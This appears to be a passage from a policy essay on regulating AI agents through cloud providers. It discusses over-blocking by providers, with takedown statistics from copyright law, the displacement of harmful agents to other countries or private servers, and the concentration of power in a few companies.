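Most of the duties in the table can avoid these problems. A provider can set default limits or disable a token without reading anyone's files, and logs can stay in the customer's storage until investigators get a warrant. Lu accepts that governments can require reports of objective measurements, such as processing power and the length of a training run, but those measurements reveal almost nothing about whether an agent is doing harm. Regulators that want to detect harmful actions in advance will need more sensitive data, and their rules will be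 harder to defend in court.

### Private companies as police

Providers may also enforce the law badly. If they face penalties for letting harm through but none for wrongly blocking a customer, they will tend to block too much.

Copyright law offers evidence of this. Since 1998, US law has protected websites from paying damages for material their users post if they remove it promptly after a valid complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material clearly didn't match the copyrighted work, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests. Overall, 28.4% raised questions about their validity.

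The system still dealt with an enormous amount of copying that courts could never have handled one case at a time, and roughly 70% of the requests raised no such questions. But mistakes are slow to correct, because the website generally has to wait at least 10 business days after a user objects before it restores the material. That delay may be tolerable for a blogger, but a wholesaler that can't pay its suppliers for two weeks could lose them.

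Orders to suspend agents would probably contain fewer mistakes than copyright complaints if only courts or regulators could issue them, because most copyright complaints come from private companies that use automated tools. The law should also require each order to name an agent or credential and to expire unless renewed. Having an official who can review appeals within hours would matter more than it does in copyright, because suspending an agent can interrupt a business immediately.

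### Displacement to other machines

Strict rules in one country may push harmful activity elsewhere. The November rule responds to such displacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid limits on chip shipments. The US is also threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential to their plan.

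Agents are much easier to move than training runs. A single server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, yet it provides only about 1% of the computing power that triggers the November rule. No plausible export control would let regulators find every such server, and many are already privately owned.

A harmful agent still has to reach its victim, however. If a regulator required banks to delay first payments to new accounts, the delay would apply to an agent running on a criminal's own computer as well as one on AWS. Governments can therefore limit displacement by putting some duties on the services that receive agents' requests. This works well for banks, which regulators already supervise, but not for individuals whom an agent contacts directly.

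### Power in a few companies

Regulation through providers would also give a few companies more power over everyone else. Heim and colleagues expect their plan to have little effect on competition because it covers only the largest providers and customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning doesn't apply to agents, because a rule about their payments or deletions would cover thousands of small businesses. Small cloud hosts might also lose customers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google if they couldn't afford to comply.

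Governments could misuse this power too. An official who can order three companies to suspend an account could cut off a newspaper or a political opponent from most of the tools they need. Publishing each order after a short delay and letting the customer challenge it in court would make such misuse harder to hide.

Exempting small hosts would protect competition but give criminals an obvious place to go. A better compromise is to require only simple duties of every host. Even a small company can keep basic logs and have an engineer on call to carry out a suspension order. Far fewer companies could afford to run a classifier on every tool call and employ people to review what it flags.
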